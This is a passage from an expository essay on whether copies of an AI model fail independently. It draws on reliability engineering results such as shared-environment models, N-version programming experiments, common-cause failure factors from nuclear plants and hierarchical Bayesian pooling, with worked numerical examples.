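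In their model, engineers have measured each component's failure rate in a laboratory. Component i fails there at a constant rate λᵢ, so its lifetime has an exponential distribution, the continuous-time counterpart of a fixed chance of failure per task. In use, an unknown factor η multiplies every rate. If η is 2, every component fails at twice its laboratory rate, and if η is 0.5, at half. Lai (1987), in *Letter to the editor*, pictures this as dividing the lifetime each component would have had in the laboratory by the same random number.

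Given η, the lifetimes T₁ and T₂ are independent, and the chance that they exceed t₁ and t₂ is

exp(−η (λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂))

Lindley and Singpurwalla describe the uncertainty about η by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Call its shape a and its rate b, so that its mean is a/b. For a gamma-distributed η, the average of exp(−ηs) is (1 + s/b)⁻ᵃ for any positive s. Setting s = λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ gives the joint survival function:

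P(T₁ > t₁, T₂ > t₂) = (1 + (λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂)/b)⁻ᵃ

Multiplying the two separate survival probabilities would give

(1 + (λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂)/b + λ₁λ₂t₁t₂/b²)⁻ᵃ

which is always smaller for positive times, because of the extra term inside the brackets.

The correlation takes a few more steps. Given η, the lifetime Tᵢ has mean 1/(λᵢη) and variance 1/(λᵢη)². The covariance of the two lifetimes comes entirely from the uncertainty about their means:

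Cov(T₁, T₂) = Var(1/η) / (λ₁λ₂)

Each lifetime's own variance includes the scatter around its mean as well:

Var(Tᵢ) = (E[1/η²] + Var(1/η)) / λᵢ²

For the gamma distribution, E[1/η²] = b²/((a − 1)(a − 2)) and Var(1/η) = b²/((a − 1)²(a − 2)). Their sum is a × Var(1/η), so dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations leaves

Corr(T₁, T₂) = 1/a

The variances are finite only if a is greater than 2, so the correlation in this model is below 1/2. As a increases, meaning that the assessor knows the environment better, the correlation approaches zero. The laboratory failure rates do not affect the correlation.

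Suppose that a and b are both 3 and that each component fails at a rate of once a year in the laboratory. The mean of η is then 1, so we expect conditions in use to be as harsh as those in the laboratory. Each component survives a year with probability 42%. Both survive with probability 21.6% and both fail with probability 37%, whereas the product rule would give 17.8% and 33%. If one component survives the year, the probability that the other does too rises from 42% to 51%.

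When the environment is unknown, a long run without failure also suggests that conditions are mild. In the example, the expected failure rate of a component that does not wear out falls from 1 to 0.75 failures per year after it survives one year, although the component itself has not improved.

For copies of an AI model, the developer's test set corresponds to the laboratory. A million test tasks may determine λ precisely, but users may send longer documents, vaguer requests or more deliberate attacks than the testers did. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce the uncertainty about η. This is a more serious difficulty for defenders of the product rule than a shortage of test data, because η applies to the whole fleet and can be learned only from experience in use. A single η is too simple, however, since a legal assistant and a customer-service agent may face very different conditions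 even if they use the same weights.

Traffic data show how badly an assumption of independence can fail when conditions are shared. Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, used a model developed from the 1986 one to predict travel times along 8.26 miles of a Chicago expressway. They divided the road into 16 segments and assumed that the segments' travel times were independent given a common environment of weather, accidents and congestion. When they left out the common environment and treated the segments as independent, ranges meant to contain 90% of journey times contained only 34–37% of them. With the common environment, the ranges contained 95.4%.

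The independent version failed because delays on separate segments did not average out. Travel times on neighbouring segments had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The better model's ranges were somewhat too wide, and it gives every pair of segments the same correlation, although neighbouring segments were more strongly correlated than distant ones. Jams also spread from one segment to the next, which has no obvious counterpart among copies that never communicate. The result is evidence about how much error comes from ignoring a common environment, but the amount could be quite different for AI models.

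In the same period, Singpurwalla and Youngren relaxed the assumptions of the 1986 model by letting the environment change over time, with stress arriving in sudden shocks of different sizes. One shock can destroy both components at the same instant, an event that has probability zero in the 1986 model.

Bandyopadhyay and Basu (1990), in *On a generalization of a model by Lindley and Singpurwalla*, objected that even laboratory lifetimes need not be independent. Their model includes shocks that hit both components, as well as the unknown factor η, so the lifetimes are no longer independent given η. Singpurwalla and colleagues left this kind of generalization open in 2017. If two-fifths of each component's laboratory failures in the example above come from such shocks, each component still has a 42% chance of surviving a year, but the chance that both survive rises from 21.6% to 28%. Without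 these shocks, their formulas give the same correlation as Lindley and Singpurwalla's, 1/a.

In *On exchangeable, causal and cascading failures*, Lindley and Singpurwalla (2002) later moved from a shared environment to failures that affect one another, as in power grids and the internet. They argue that exchangeability is a meaningful setting for these interactions too, and divide dependent failures into causal and cascading ones. Copies that pass work to each other could fail in these ways, but the shared-propensity model leaves such failures out because it assumes that nothing that happens to one component changes another's propensity.

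### The hazard potential

Singpurwalla (2006), in *The hazard potential*, looks for a source of dependence inside the components rather than in their common environment. He imagines that each component starts with an unknown amount of a resource, its *hazard potential*, and fails when it has used up that amount. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On competing risks and degradation processes*, credits Sedyakin with the idea of an unknown resource, and presents the resource's probability distribution and the rule for when a component fails as new.

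Let h(t) be an item's *hazard rate*, roughly its chance of failing in the next moment if it has survived until time t, and let H(t) be the total hazard accumulated by then. The item survives to time t with probability exp(−H(t)), which is also the probability that an exponential random variable X with mean 1 exceeds H(t). So we can describe the item as failing when H(t) reaches X, which is called its *hazard potential*. A harsher environment makes H(t) grow faster but leaves X unchanged.

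*On competing risk and degradation processes* (Singpurwalla, 2006) attributes dependent lifetimes to dependent hazard potentials, which reflect "commonalities of design, manufacture, or genetic make-up". The weights shared by copies of an AI model are a clear case of common design. Treating the hazard potential, X, as a resource fits less well, because copies do not run down as they work. X is better understood as the amount of exposure a copy can take before it meets an input that makes it fail.

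Singpurwalla derives bounds for a series system whose components have accumulated hazards H₁(t) to Hₖ(t):

exp(−(H₁(t) + … + Hₖ(t))) ≤ P(all survive to t) ≤ exp(−max(H₁(t), …, Hₖ(t)))

The product rule gives the lower bound. The probability of joint survival equals the upper bound if every component has the same hazard potential, because the one with the largest accumulated hazard then always fails first. For ten copies that each have a 10% chance of failing in a month, the chance that all ten survive lies between 35% and 90%. If the copies had the same hazard potential and accumulated hazard at the same rate, they would all fail at the same moment.

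The lower bound holds only if the hazard potentials are not negatively dependent, though Singpurwalla presents it as general. In his example using a distribution from the statistician Emil Gumbel, the survival probability is exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + θH₁H₂)), which is below the bound whenever θ is positive. A common design seems unlikely to produce negative dependence, so this restriction affects the result's generality more than its use for copies of one model.

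The range from 35% to 90% is wide because each hazard rate describes only one item. In this theory, an assessor can know every copy's hazard rate exactly and still not know whether the copies will fail separately or together. If the copies instead share an unknown p, their lifetimes become independent once the assessor learns p.

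## The common-cause objection: failing together at a known rate

Engineers who build redundant systems would object that copies can fail together even when p is known exactly, because one input reaches them all or one fault disables them all. Zio's *Dependent Failures* gives an example from hardware. Each component is out of action 20% of the time, and a designer wants the system to be out of action with probability below one in ten billion. By the product rule, fifteen components in parallel are enough. But if all fifteen run off one power supply, which fails with probability one in 100,000, the system fails with at least that probability, which is about 300,000 times what the product rule gives.

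All the rates in this example are known, so it meets the first condition of the two-stage argument, that the propensities are independent. It violates the second, that the outcomes are independent given those propensities.

In software, a design fault can be a common cause of failure, like the power supply. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that extra copies of a program give no guarantee against design faults, because every copy contains the same ones. An ordinary program either always fails on a given input or never does, so copies that receive the same input either all fail or all work.

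Copies of a language model need not all fail together, since each makes its own random draws as it picks words. The mathematics for cases between independent failure and always failing together comes from research on programs that different people wrote for the same job.

### The input as a common cause

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Supporters of the method hoped that the programs would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that they probably would not, even if the teams never influenced one another.

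Let p(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. For copies of a language model, the randomness comes from the choice of words instead of the choice of programmer. Once x is fixed, n programs fail independently, so all of them fail with probability p(x)ⁿ. But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over the random input X gives

P(all n fail) = E[p(X)ⁿ]

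For two programs this is m² + Var(p(X)), where m is the average failure rate, just as for an unknown shared p.

Suppose m is 1%. If every input is equally difficult, p(x) is 0.01 everywhere and all n programs fail together with probability 0.01ⁿ, as the product rule predicts. If instead one input in a hundred always causes failure and the others never do, p(x)ⁿ equals p(x), and all n programs fail together with probability 1% however large n is. Every other case lies between these two. The average of p(X)ⁿ is at least mⁿ, because the function pⁿ curves upwards, and at most m, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never increases it.

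Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence requires p(x) to be the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can be large even when the average failure rate is low. In one of their examples, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is about 0.0002. Yet two programs both fail on about six inputs in a million, some 145 times as many as the product rule predicts. To get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, a designer would need seventeen programs, compared with five if they failed independently.

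In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, but almost all the risk comes from two inputs, one that 60% of programs fail on and another that 70% fail on. If one program fails, the input was probably one of those two, so the chance that a second program fails on it rises from 0.58% to 64%.

This is the same mathematics as the coin of unknown bias, but the hidden shared quantity is now the difficulty of the input. If the assessor is unsure of m as well as of the input's difficulty, the covariance between two copies' outcomes on the same input has two parts:

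E[Var(p(X) | m)] + Var(m)

Testing reduces the second part, the uncertainty about m, but not the first, the variation in difficulty. For the earlier model that misses half of the subtle mistakes, which make up 2% of all mistakes, the variation in difficulty contributes 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049. After 100 failures in 10,000 tests, the uncertainty about m contributes only about 0.000001, nearly 5,000 times less. Defending the product rule against the two-stage argument by testing more therefore removes only the smaller part.

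Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and so never fail together. Copies of one model cannot differ in this way, because p(x) is the same function for all of them.

Small differences in their inputs may still keep copies of a model from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pairs tolerated 82% of software failures, since many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. In an experiment with other programs, the probability that a retry with slightly altered input would also fail ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. So rewording the prompt for each copy could remove most of the dependence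 between their failures or almost none of it.

### Deliberately different versions

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the teams have to work in different ways, for instance in different programming languages. Each method of development, A or B, then has its own difficulty function. A program from each fails on the same input with probability

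E[p_A(X) p_B(X)] = m_A m_B + Cov(p_A(X), p_B(X))

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose that model A misses half of one subtle kind of mistake, model B misses half of another, and each kind makes up 2% of all mistakes. Each model then misses 1% of mistakes overall, and they never miss the same one if the two kinds don't overlap. But if half of the mistakes that are hard for A are also hard for B, both models miss a mistake with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%. This is 25 times the 0.01% that the product rule gives, but half the 0.5% for two copies of A.

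A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because 2ab is never greater than a² + b². It can still do worse than two copies of the better model if the other model is bad enough. Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, a system that fails only when every program fails does best when its programs are spread as evenly as possible among all the available methods. Five programs from three methods should be divided 2–2–1, not 3–1–1. This rule does not apply to a majority vote of three, where a mixture of methods can be worse than a single method.

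Although negative covariance is easy to imagine, it is hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation between methods from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative result came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between programs rather than assume a value for it.

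Diversity also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it believed diversity would restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every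 version. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 inputs with two or more failures. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher. Uncertainty about the failure rates cannot explain the excess, because Knight and Leveson measured those rates on the same million inputs.

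Some pairs were much further from independence than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they failed together 325 times.

People who never spoke to each other wrote programs that failed on the same inputs because they made similar mistakes. Each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first program failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

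The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In the critics' own experiment, with six programs in six languages, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

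Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. As far as they could find, the UCLA group had never tested whether failures were independent. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence and included one of their critics as a participant. This is their side of the dispute, but their point about faults and failures is right. It was still unknown whether professional programmers working on a larger system would show less dependence, and Knight and Leveson had said in their original paper that the result might not extend to other programs.

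The critics' remedies, stricter isolation of teams and a freer choice of algorithms, would do little for copies of one model. These remedies help separate authors make different mistakes, but the copies don't have separate authors.

Redundancy still improved reliability on average in the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, a reduction by a factor of about seventeen. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the factor would have been about 600. Littlewood and colleagues add that some votes of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain isn't guaranteed for a particular system.

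### Faults that strike several units

Copies working on separate tasks can still stop together, because many shared causes, such as a bad update or a broken connection, are not inputs. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides a shared cause into a *root cause*, which explains why a unit failed, and a *coupling factor*, which explains why several did. His list of typical coupling factors includes "same software" and the same design, procedures and environment, all of which copies of a model can share.

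Engineers seldom have enough data to model every shared cause separately, so they use formulas with a few parameters. The most common is the *beta-factor model*. Let Q be the chance that a unit fails in a given period, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that strikes every unit at once. When Q is small,

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The second term is the product rule for the remaining, independent failures, and it soon becomes negligible as n grows. The first term doesn't depend on n. With Q at 1% and β at 10%, three units all fail with probability 0.1%, a thousand times the probability the product rule gives, and adding a fourth unit barely lowers it.

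IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices that carry out commands. Even the lowest of these values makes the failure of all three units about 50 times as likely as the product rule gives. There is no reason to expect these ranges to hold for copies of an AI model. For design faults in identical, deterministic programs that always receive the same input, β is 1.

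The beta-factor model allows a unit to fail alone or with all the others, and nothing in between. The *binomial failure rate model*, which Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, credits to William Vesely, is more flexible. Each unit fails by itself at rate λ. Shocks also hit the whole system at rate μ, and each unit fails in a shock with probability c, independently of the others. The rate at which exactly i of m units fail together, for i of 2 or more, is

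μ × C(m, i) × cⁱ (1 − c)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. The rate at which k particular units fail together is simpler, μcᵏ. If c is 1, every shock is fatal to all the units and the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

With one shock a year and c = ½, three particular copies all fail in the same shock about once every eight years, and ten particular copies about once every 1,024 years. Extra copies therefore help, as long as each shock leaves some of them working. If some shocks are worse than others, the rate at which k particular copies fail together becomes μE[cᵏ], which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with shocks in place of inputs. The worst shocks then account for most of the cases in which many copies fail.

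Atwood describes a nuclear industry report in which 96 control rods failed to insert fully. The report listed oil leaking past 96 independent piston seals as a possible cause. Even if each seal leaked half the time, the chance of all 96 leaking independently would be about one in 10²⁹. Atwood rejected this coincidence and assumed a common cause that the reporter had missed. A common-cause shock is harder to catch when it happens to disable only one unit, because it looks like an ordinary single failure.

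The third model, by the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, describes lifetimes directly. One kind of shock destroys only unit 1 and arrives at rate λ₁, another destroys only unit 2 and arrives at rate λ₂, and a third destroys both and arrives at rate λ₁₂. The three arrive independently. Both units outlive times t₁ and t₂ with probability

P(T₁ > t₁, T₂ > t₂) = exp(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂ − λ₁₂ max(t₁, t₂))

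The maximum appears because the common shock must not occur before the later of the two times. The units fail at the same instant with probability λ₁₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), the chance that the common shock comes first.

Suppose each unit fails at a known total rate of once a year, and two-fifths of its failures come from the common shock. Then λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.6 and λ₁₂ is 0.4. Each unit survives a year with probability 37%. Both survive with probability 20% (the product rule gives 13.5%), and both fail with probability 47% (the product rule gives 40%). They fail at the same moment in one case out of four. With more units, the full model needs a separate rate for every group of units that could fail together, or 1,023 rates for ten units, so engineers usually use the simpler models.

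### Exchangeable but not independent given the rate

The units in these models can be exchangeable. Many of the models share a symmetry assumption, listed by Rausand, that every combination with the same number of failed units has the same probability. This is the definition of exchangeability for yes-or-no outcomes. In the Marshall–Olkin model, swapping the two units leaves the formula unchanged if λ₁ equals λ₂.

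So the common-cause objection is compatible with exchangeability. It applies to the further assumption that copies fail independently once the assessor knows the one long-run failure rate they share. By de Finetti's theorem, outcomes in an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent given *some* shared quantity, but the theorem does not establish that this quantity is the long-run rate of a single copy.

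In the beta-factor model, for example, if Q is 1% and β is 10%, the mixing distribution for a single period puts a weight of 0.001 on a propensity of 1, when the shared cause strikes, and a weight of 0.999 on a propensity of about 0.009, when it doesn't. The average propensity is 1%. The copies fail independently given whether the shared cause strikes. Similarly, lifetimes in the Marshall–Olkin model are independent given the time of the common shock.

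Singpurwalla and colleagues could therefore accept the objection by letting the shared propensity vary with the input or the period. Their calculations would keep the same form, but the variance would no longer shrink to zero as test results accumulate.

An operator could easily overlook this kind of dependence. If inputs arrive at random, one copy's record looks the same as independent failures at a fixed rate. Testing a thousand copies one at a time, each on fresh inputs, would estimate that rate very well but wouldn't show whether copies fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found the dependence because they gave every program the same million inputs.

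### Shared causes and cascades

Copies can also fail together because one failure leads to another. For example, one copy might misread a contract, and a second copy that relies on the first one's summary might draft the wrong reply. Rausand calls this a *cascading failure*, in which a failing unit shifts its load to its neighbours and some of them fail in turn. He distinguishes it from a common-cause failure, where the cause affects each unit directly.

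The distinction matters for prevention. A check between the two copies, or a rule that the second copy must read the contract itself, can stop the misreading from spreading, but neither helps if both copies misread the same clause. Replacing the second copy with a different model reduces the risk of a shared misreading, but that model will still go wrong if it trusts a false summary.

Cascades can occur between dissimilar units, and they often break exchangeability. If copy A always passes its work to copy B, then A's failures endanger B but B's don't endanger A, so relabelling the copies changes the probabilities. If any copy may pass work to any other, and the assessor doesn't know which will do so, the copies can still be exchangeable.

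Using a simple model, Lindley and Singpurwalla concluded that what they call causal failures harm the reliability of networks such as the power grid more than cascades do, contrary to what designers and operators commonly believe. However, *Stochastic models of cascading failures*, which builds on their definition, notes that cascading failure has no established mathematical definition. Which kind of failure does more harm may therefore depend on how the two are defined.

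### Identical software in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to put numbers on common causes, because the risk models for nuclear plants include them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the current practice. Analysts mostly use a refinement of the beta-factor model with several *alpha factors*. The factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of the m units in a group fail:

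αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of recorded events with k failed units. Unlike β, these factors can describe a cause that disables some of the units and spares the rest.

Recent versions of the model use separate factors for each type of cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 1.1% over all causes but 3.5% for environmental causes, such as heat or debris. An engineer who finds one pump out of action should therefore worry more about the other if debris caused the failure than if a worn part did. Similarly, an operator who knows that one AI copy failed on a phrase any user could type can better judge the risk to the other copies than one who knows only that it failed.

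Software is a harder case. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of common-cause failure. In an internal one, redundant software that performs the same function fails in several channels at once. In an external one, a single failure in a digital system disables several pieces of equipment, perhaps in different parts of the plant. They write that the rules on redundant and diverse digital systems mainly address the external kind, and that analysts should represent it explicitly in the logic of the plant model instead of using the statistical factors developed for hardware.

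The regulator is still looking for data on redundant software with the same function. In fiscal year 2024 it asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could supply failure rates and common-cause factors for digital systems, and the study was unfinished in July 2026. The records may contain few cases. Across all types of equipment in the regulator's database, common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, which makes the factors harder to estimate.

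Operators of AI models therefore cannot yet take a figure for identical software from the nuclear industry. But they can run thousands of copies on the same inputs and count how often the copies fail together, which is impractical with pumps.

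## The objection that copies are not interchangeable

When an operator tests a thousand copies on the same inputs, the copies differ only in their random draws. Deployed copies also differ in their instructions, filters and machines. Some serve the public and others only the company's own staff, and some can delete files while others can only write text. A person may review every output of one copy and none of another's.

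An assessor who knows of such differences will not treat the copies as exchangeable. Suppose copy A serves the public and fails on 3% of tasks, while copies B and C serve staff and each fail on 0.1%. If each copy does one task and exactly one fails, the probability that it is A is 94%. If the copies were exchangeable, that probability would be one in three.

The same weights can have very different failure rates in different jobs. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions (*HiBayES*, 2025). It got 47% of the coding problems and 84% of the reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers would give a failure rate of about 22%, which is far too low for a copy that writes code and too high for one that answers reasoning questions.

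Performance depends on settings too. Luettgau and colleagues also ran two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. More reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers, raised o3-mini's success rate at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Performance also varies with the user's language. *DEPART* (2026) compares models across languages and finds that every model's scores rose in steps from the languages with the fewest resources to those with the most.

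So the objection is right about equal failure rates. But copies can have different failure rates without failing independently.

### Different rates from one population

Statisticians usually reply with a *hierarchical model*, in which the copies' failure rates are exchangeable rather than equal. Copy i has its own rate pᵢ, which the assessor treats as a random draw from a population of deployments with parameters θ, such as its average and spread. The rates may differ widely, but the assessor cannot say beforehand which copies will have the high ones.

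Let m(θ) be the population's average failure rate, and let each copy do one separate task. For someone who knows θ, two copies fail independently, because their rates and outcomes are drawn separately. For anyone else, the calculation is the same as for the coin of unknown bias, with m(θ) in place of p, so the covariance between two copies is Var(m(θ)). This measures uncertainty about the population's average and does not depend on the spread of rates within the population. If each copy does many tasks, uncertainty about the spread can also create some dependence, but an assessor who knows the whole population can still treat the copies as independent.

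Suppose the population average is either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal probability. Two copies both fail with probability

½ × 0.005² + ½ × 0.015² = 0.000125

whereas the product rule gives 0.0001. If one copy fails, the probability that the average is 1.5% rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that another copy fails on its next task rises from 1% to 1.25%. Among 100 copies, at least one fails with probability 58.7%, compared with 63.4% under the product rule.

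Differences between copies do make a single copy's failures on different tasks dependent. Suppose the operator knows that a tenth of copies fail on 10% of tasks and the rest never fail. Two different copies both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, as the product rule gives, but one copy fails on two separate tasks with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. After a copy fails, the operator should raise its probability of failing on another task to 10% and leave the probability for every other copy at 1%.

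Defenders of the product rule could therefore accept that copies differ and still multiply their failure probabilities, as long as they know the population well. But that takes data from many deployments, and running many tests in a few deployments is a poor substitute. Suppose failure rates average near 1% across deployments, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An operator who spreads a million test tasks over ten deployments learns those ten rates almost exactly, but the variance of the estimated average is still about 0.01²/10. Two new copies are then about 10% more likely to fail together than the product rule implies. With the same million tasks spread over a thousand deployments, the excess is about 0.1%.

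All these figures are for copies with separate tasks. Copies that receive the same input would also share its difficulty.

### Classes of deployment

An operator who knows which copies serve the public would not treat all the rates as draws from one population. A weaker judgement, *partial exchangeability*, is that copies are interchangeable within a class but not between classes, like the metal and plastic-coated drawing pins. The probability of a pattern of failures then depends only on how many occur in each class. If r public copies have j failures and s internal copies have k, de Finetti's formula becomes

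∫ uʲ (1 − u)ʳ⁻ʲ wᵏ (1 − w)ˢ⁻ᵏ dμ(u, w)

where u and w are the failure propensities of the two classes. The mixing distribution μ now covers both at once, so it can link them.

For example, suppose the weights have a flaw with probability 1/2. Public copies fail on 4% of tasks with the flaw and 2% without it, while internal copies fail on 0.2% with it and 0.1% without it. If one public copy fails, the probability of the flaw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The predicted failure rate then rises by a ninth for both classes, from 3% to 3.33% for public copies and from 0.15% to 0.167% for internal ones.

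Sorting copies into classes becomes impractical when they differ in many ways at once, because most classes would contain only a few copies. A regression can use the measured differences, or *covariates*, instead:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + βzᵢ + eᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that copy i fails. The baseline α applies to all the copies, zᵢ is 1 if copy i can browse the web and 0 if it can't, and β is the effect of browsing. The remainder eᵢ is what makes copy i different for reasons nobody has measured, and only these remainders need to be exchangeable. If the assessor's doubts about α and β are independent, and each eᵢ is a separate draw, the covariance between the log-odds of copies i and j is

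Var(α) + zᵢzⱼ Var(β)

Two copies that browse the web share uncertainty about both the effect of browsing and the baseline α, while any other pair shares only the uncertainty about the baseline. The shared weights mostly affect α, so measuring more differences between deployments does not remove their effect.

Statisticians had much the same dispute about schools. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne, commenting on Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith's paper about hierarchical models, asked whether exchangeability was realistic when records showed that schools differ widely and that students' test results vary with their backgrounds. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, later replied that Kempthorne had mistaken "exchangeable" for "identical". A school's earlier results can enter the model as a covariate. If the schools have little in common, the model will estimate a large spread between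 them and hardly pool their results.

Gelman's reply works for recorded differences but helps less with patterns nobody expected. Suppose a fleet has twelve failures, all in copies that the operator started on the same afternoon. An assessor who judged the whole fleet exchangeable has committed to treating these like any other twelve failures, and must give up that judgement to treat the shared start time as relevant. An operator would do better to treat exchangeability as a starting assumption and look for clusters that contradict it.

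### Pooling failure rates across nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have used hierarchical models for decades because a single plant rarely has enough failures to estimate a failure rate. *Exchangeability and hierarchical models*, a lecture handout, uses data on ten power-plant pumps. One pump failed 5 times in 94,500 hours and another failed 22 times in 10,500 hours, a rate about forty times as high. The notes still call it natural to treat the ten failure rates as exchangeable, because nothing in the data except the failures distinguishes the bad pumps.

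The notes assume that each pump's failures follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, and that the rates come from a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. If a and b were known, the estimate for a pump with x failures in t thousand hours would be

(x + a) / (t + b)

The values a = 0.7 and b = 0.93 fit these pumps reasonably well. With them, the formula reduces the rate for a pump with 4 failures in 2,100 hours from 1.90 to 1.55 per thousand hours. The rate for the pump with 22 failures in 10,500 hours falls only from 2.10 to 1.99, because that pump has a longer record. This adjustment is called *partial pooling*. An operator could use it to estimate the failure rate of a newly deployed AI copy, relying mostly on the rest of the fleet in the first weeks and on the copy's own record later.

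In practice engineers don't know a and b, so they put a further distribution over those parameters, called a *hyperprior*. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed this method for ZEDB, the main German database of failures at nuclear facilities. The method makes two assumptions:

- Given the population's parameters, one plant's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and failures.
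- Given a plant's own failure rate, its number of failures is independent of the population's parameters and of everything at the other plants.

These "two stages" are levels of a model, one for the population and one for the plants, whereas the two stages of Singpurwalla and colleagues are conditions for justifying independence. The plant model satisfies their condition that outcomes be independent given the propensities. By design, it violates their condition on the propensities themselves, because the plants' rates are independent only for someone who knows the population's parameters. Bunea and colleagues point out that if those parameters were known with certainty, data from other plants would not affect the estimate for a given plant, so there would be no reason to collect them.

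The assumptions led to a dispute in the late 1990s, when Eduard Hofer argued that two-stage models rest on the wrong "chance mechanism" and proposed his own. Bunea and colleagues reply that Hofer never states his independence assumptions and uses two that conflict, treating the plants' rates as unconditionally independent in one place and as independent given the population's parameters in another.

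Both can hold only if the population's parameters, θ, have no effect on the plants' rates. Let f(θ) be the probability, given θ, that a plant's rate falls in some range. As with the coin, rates that are independent given θ are also independent outright only if the variance of f(θ) is zero. In that case, data from one plant could not be used to learn about another. Bunea and colleagues give only their own account of Hofer's model, but the mathematical point holds even if that account is inaccurate.

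Even when the assumptions about independence are sound, the estimated failure rate may be unreliable. In one of the ZEDB test cases, with three plants and a single failure among them, Bunea and colleagues found that the median failure rate was about three times as high with a gamma population distribution as with a lognormal one, another common choice. Earlier work had found that the range of population parameters included in a gamma calculation could change the results by a factor of five. Watching the same plants for longer doesn't fully remove this sensitivity, because with only about ten plants the hyperprior always has some influence.

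A simpler method estimates the population from the other plants and then treats it as known. It fails if no plant has had a failure, and an AI operator concerned with rare, serious failures is likely to be in that position. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* describes two-stage Bayes as an older approach that analysts adopted partly because their computers were limited. Modern software can fit the whole hierarchy at once.

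### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Researchers have recently begun to analyse AI test results in the same way. In the GAIA data, Luettgau and colleagues noticed that AI models usually either passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared across tasks, fitted the data better than one without that variation. They used a beta distribution with concentration φ, for which the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(φ + 1). When φ is small, most tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed.

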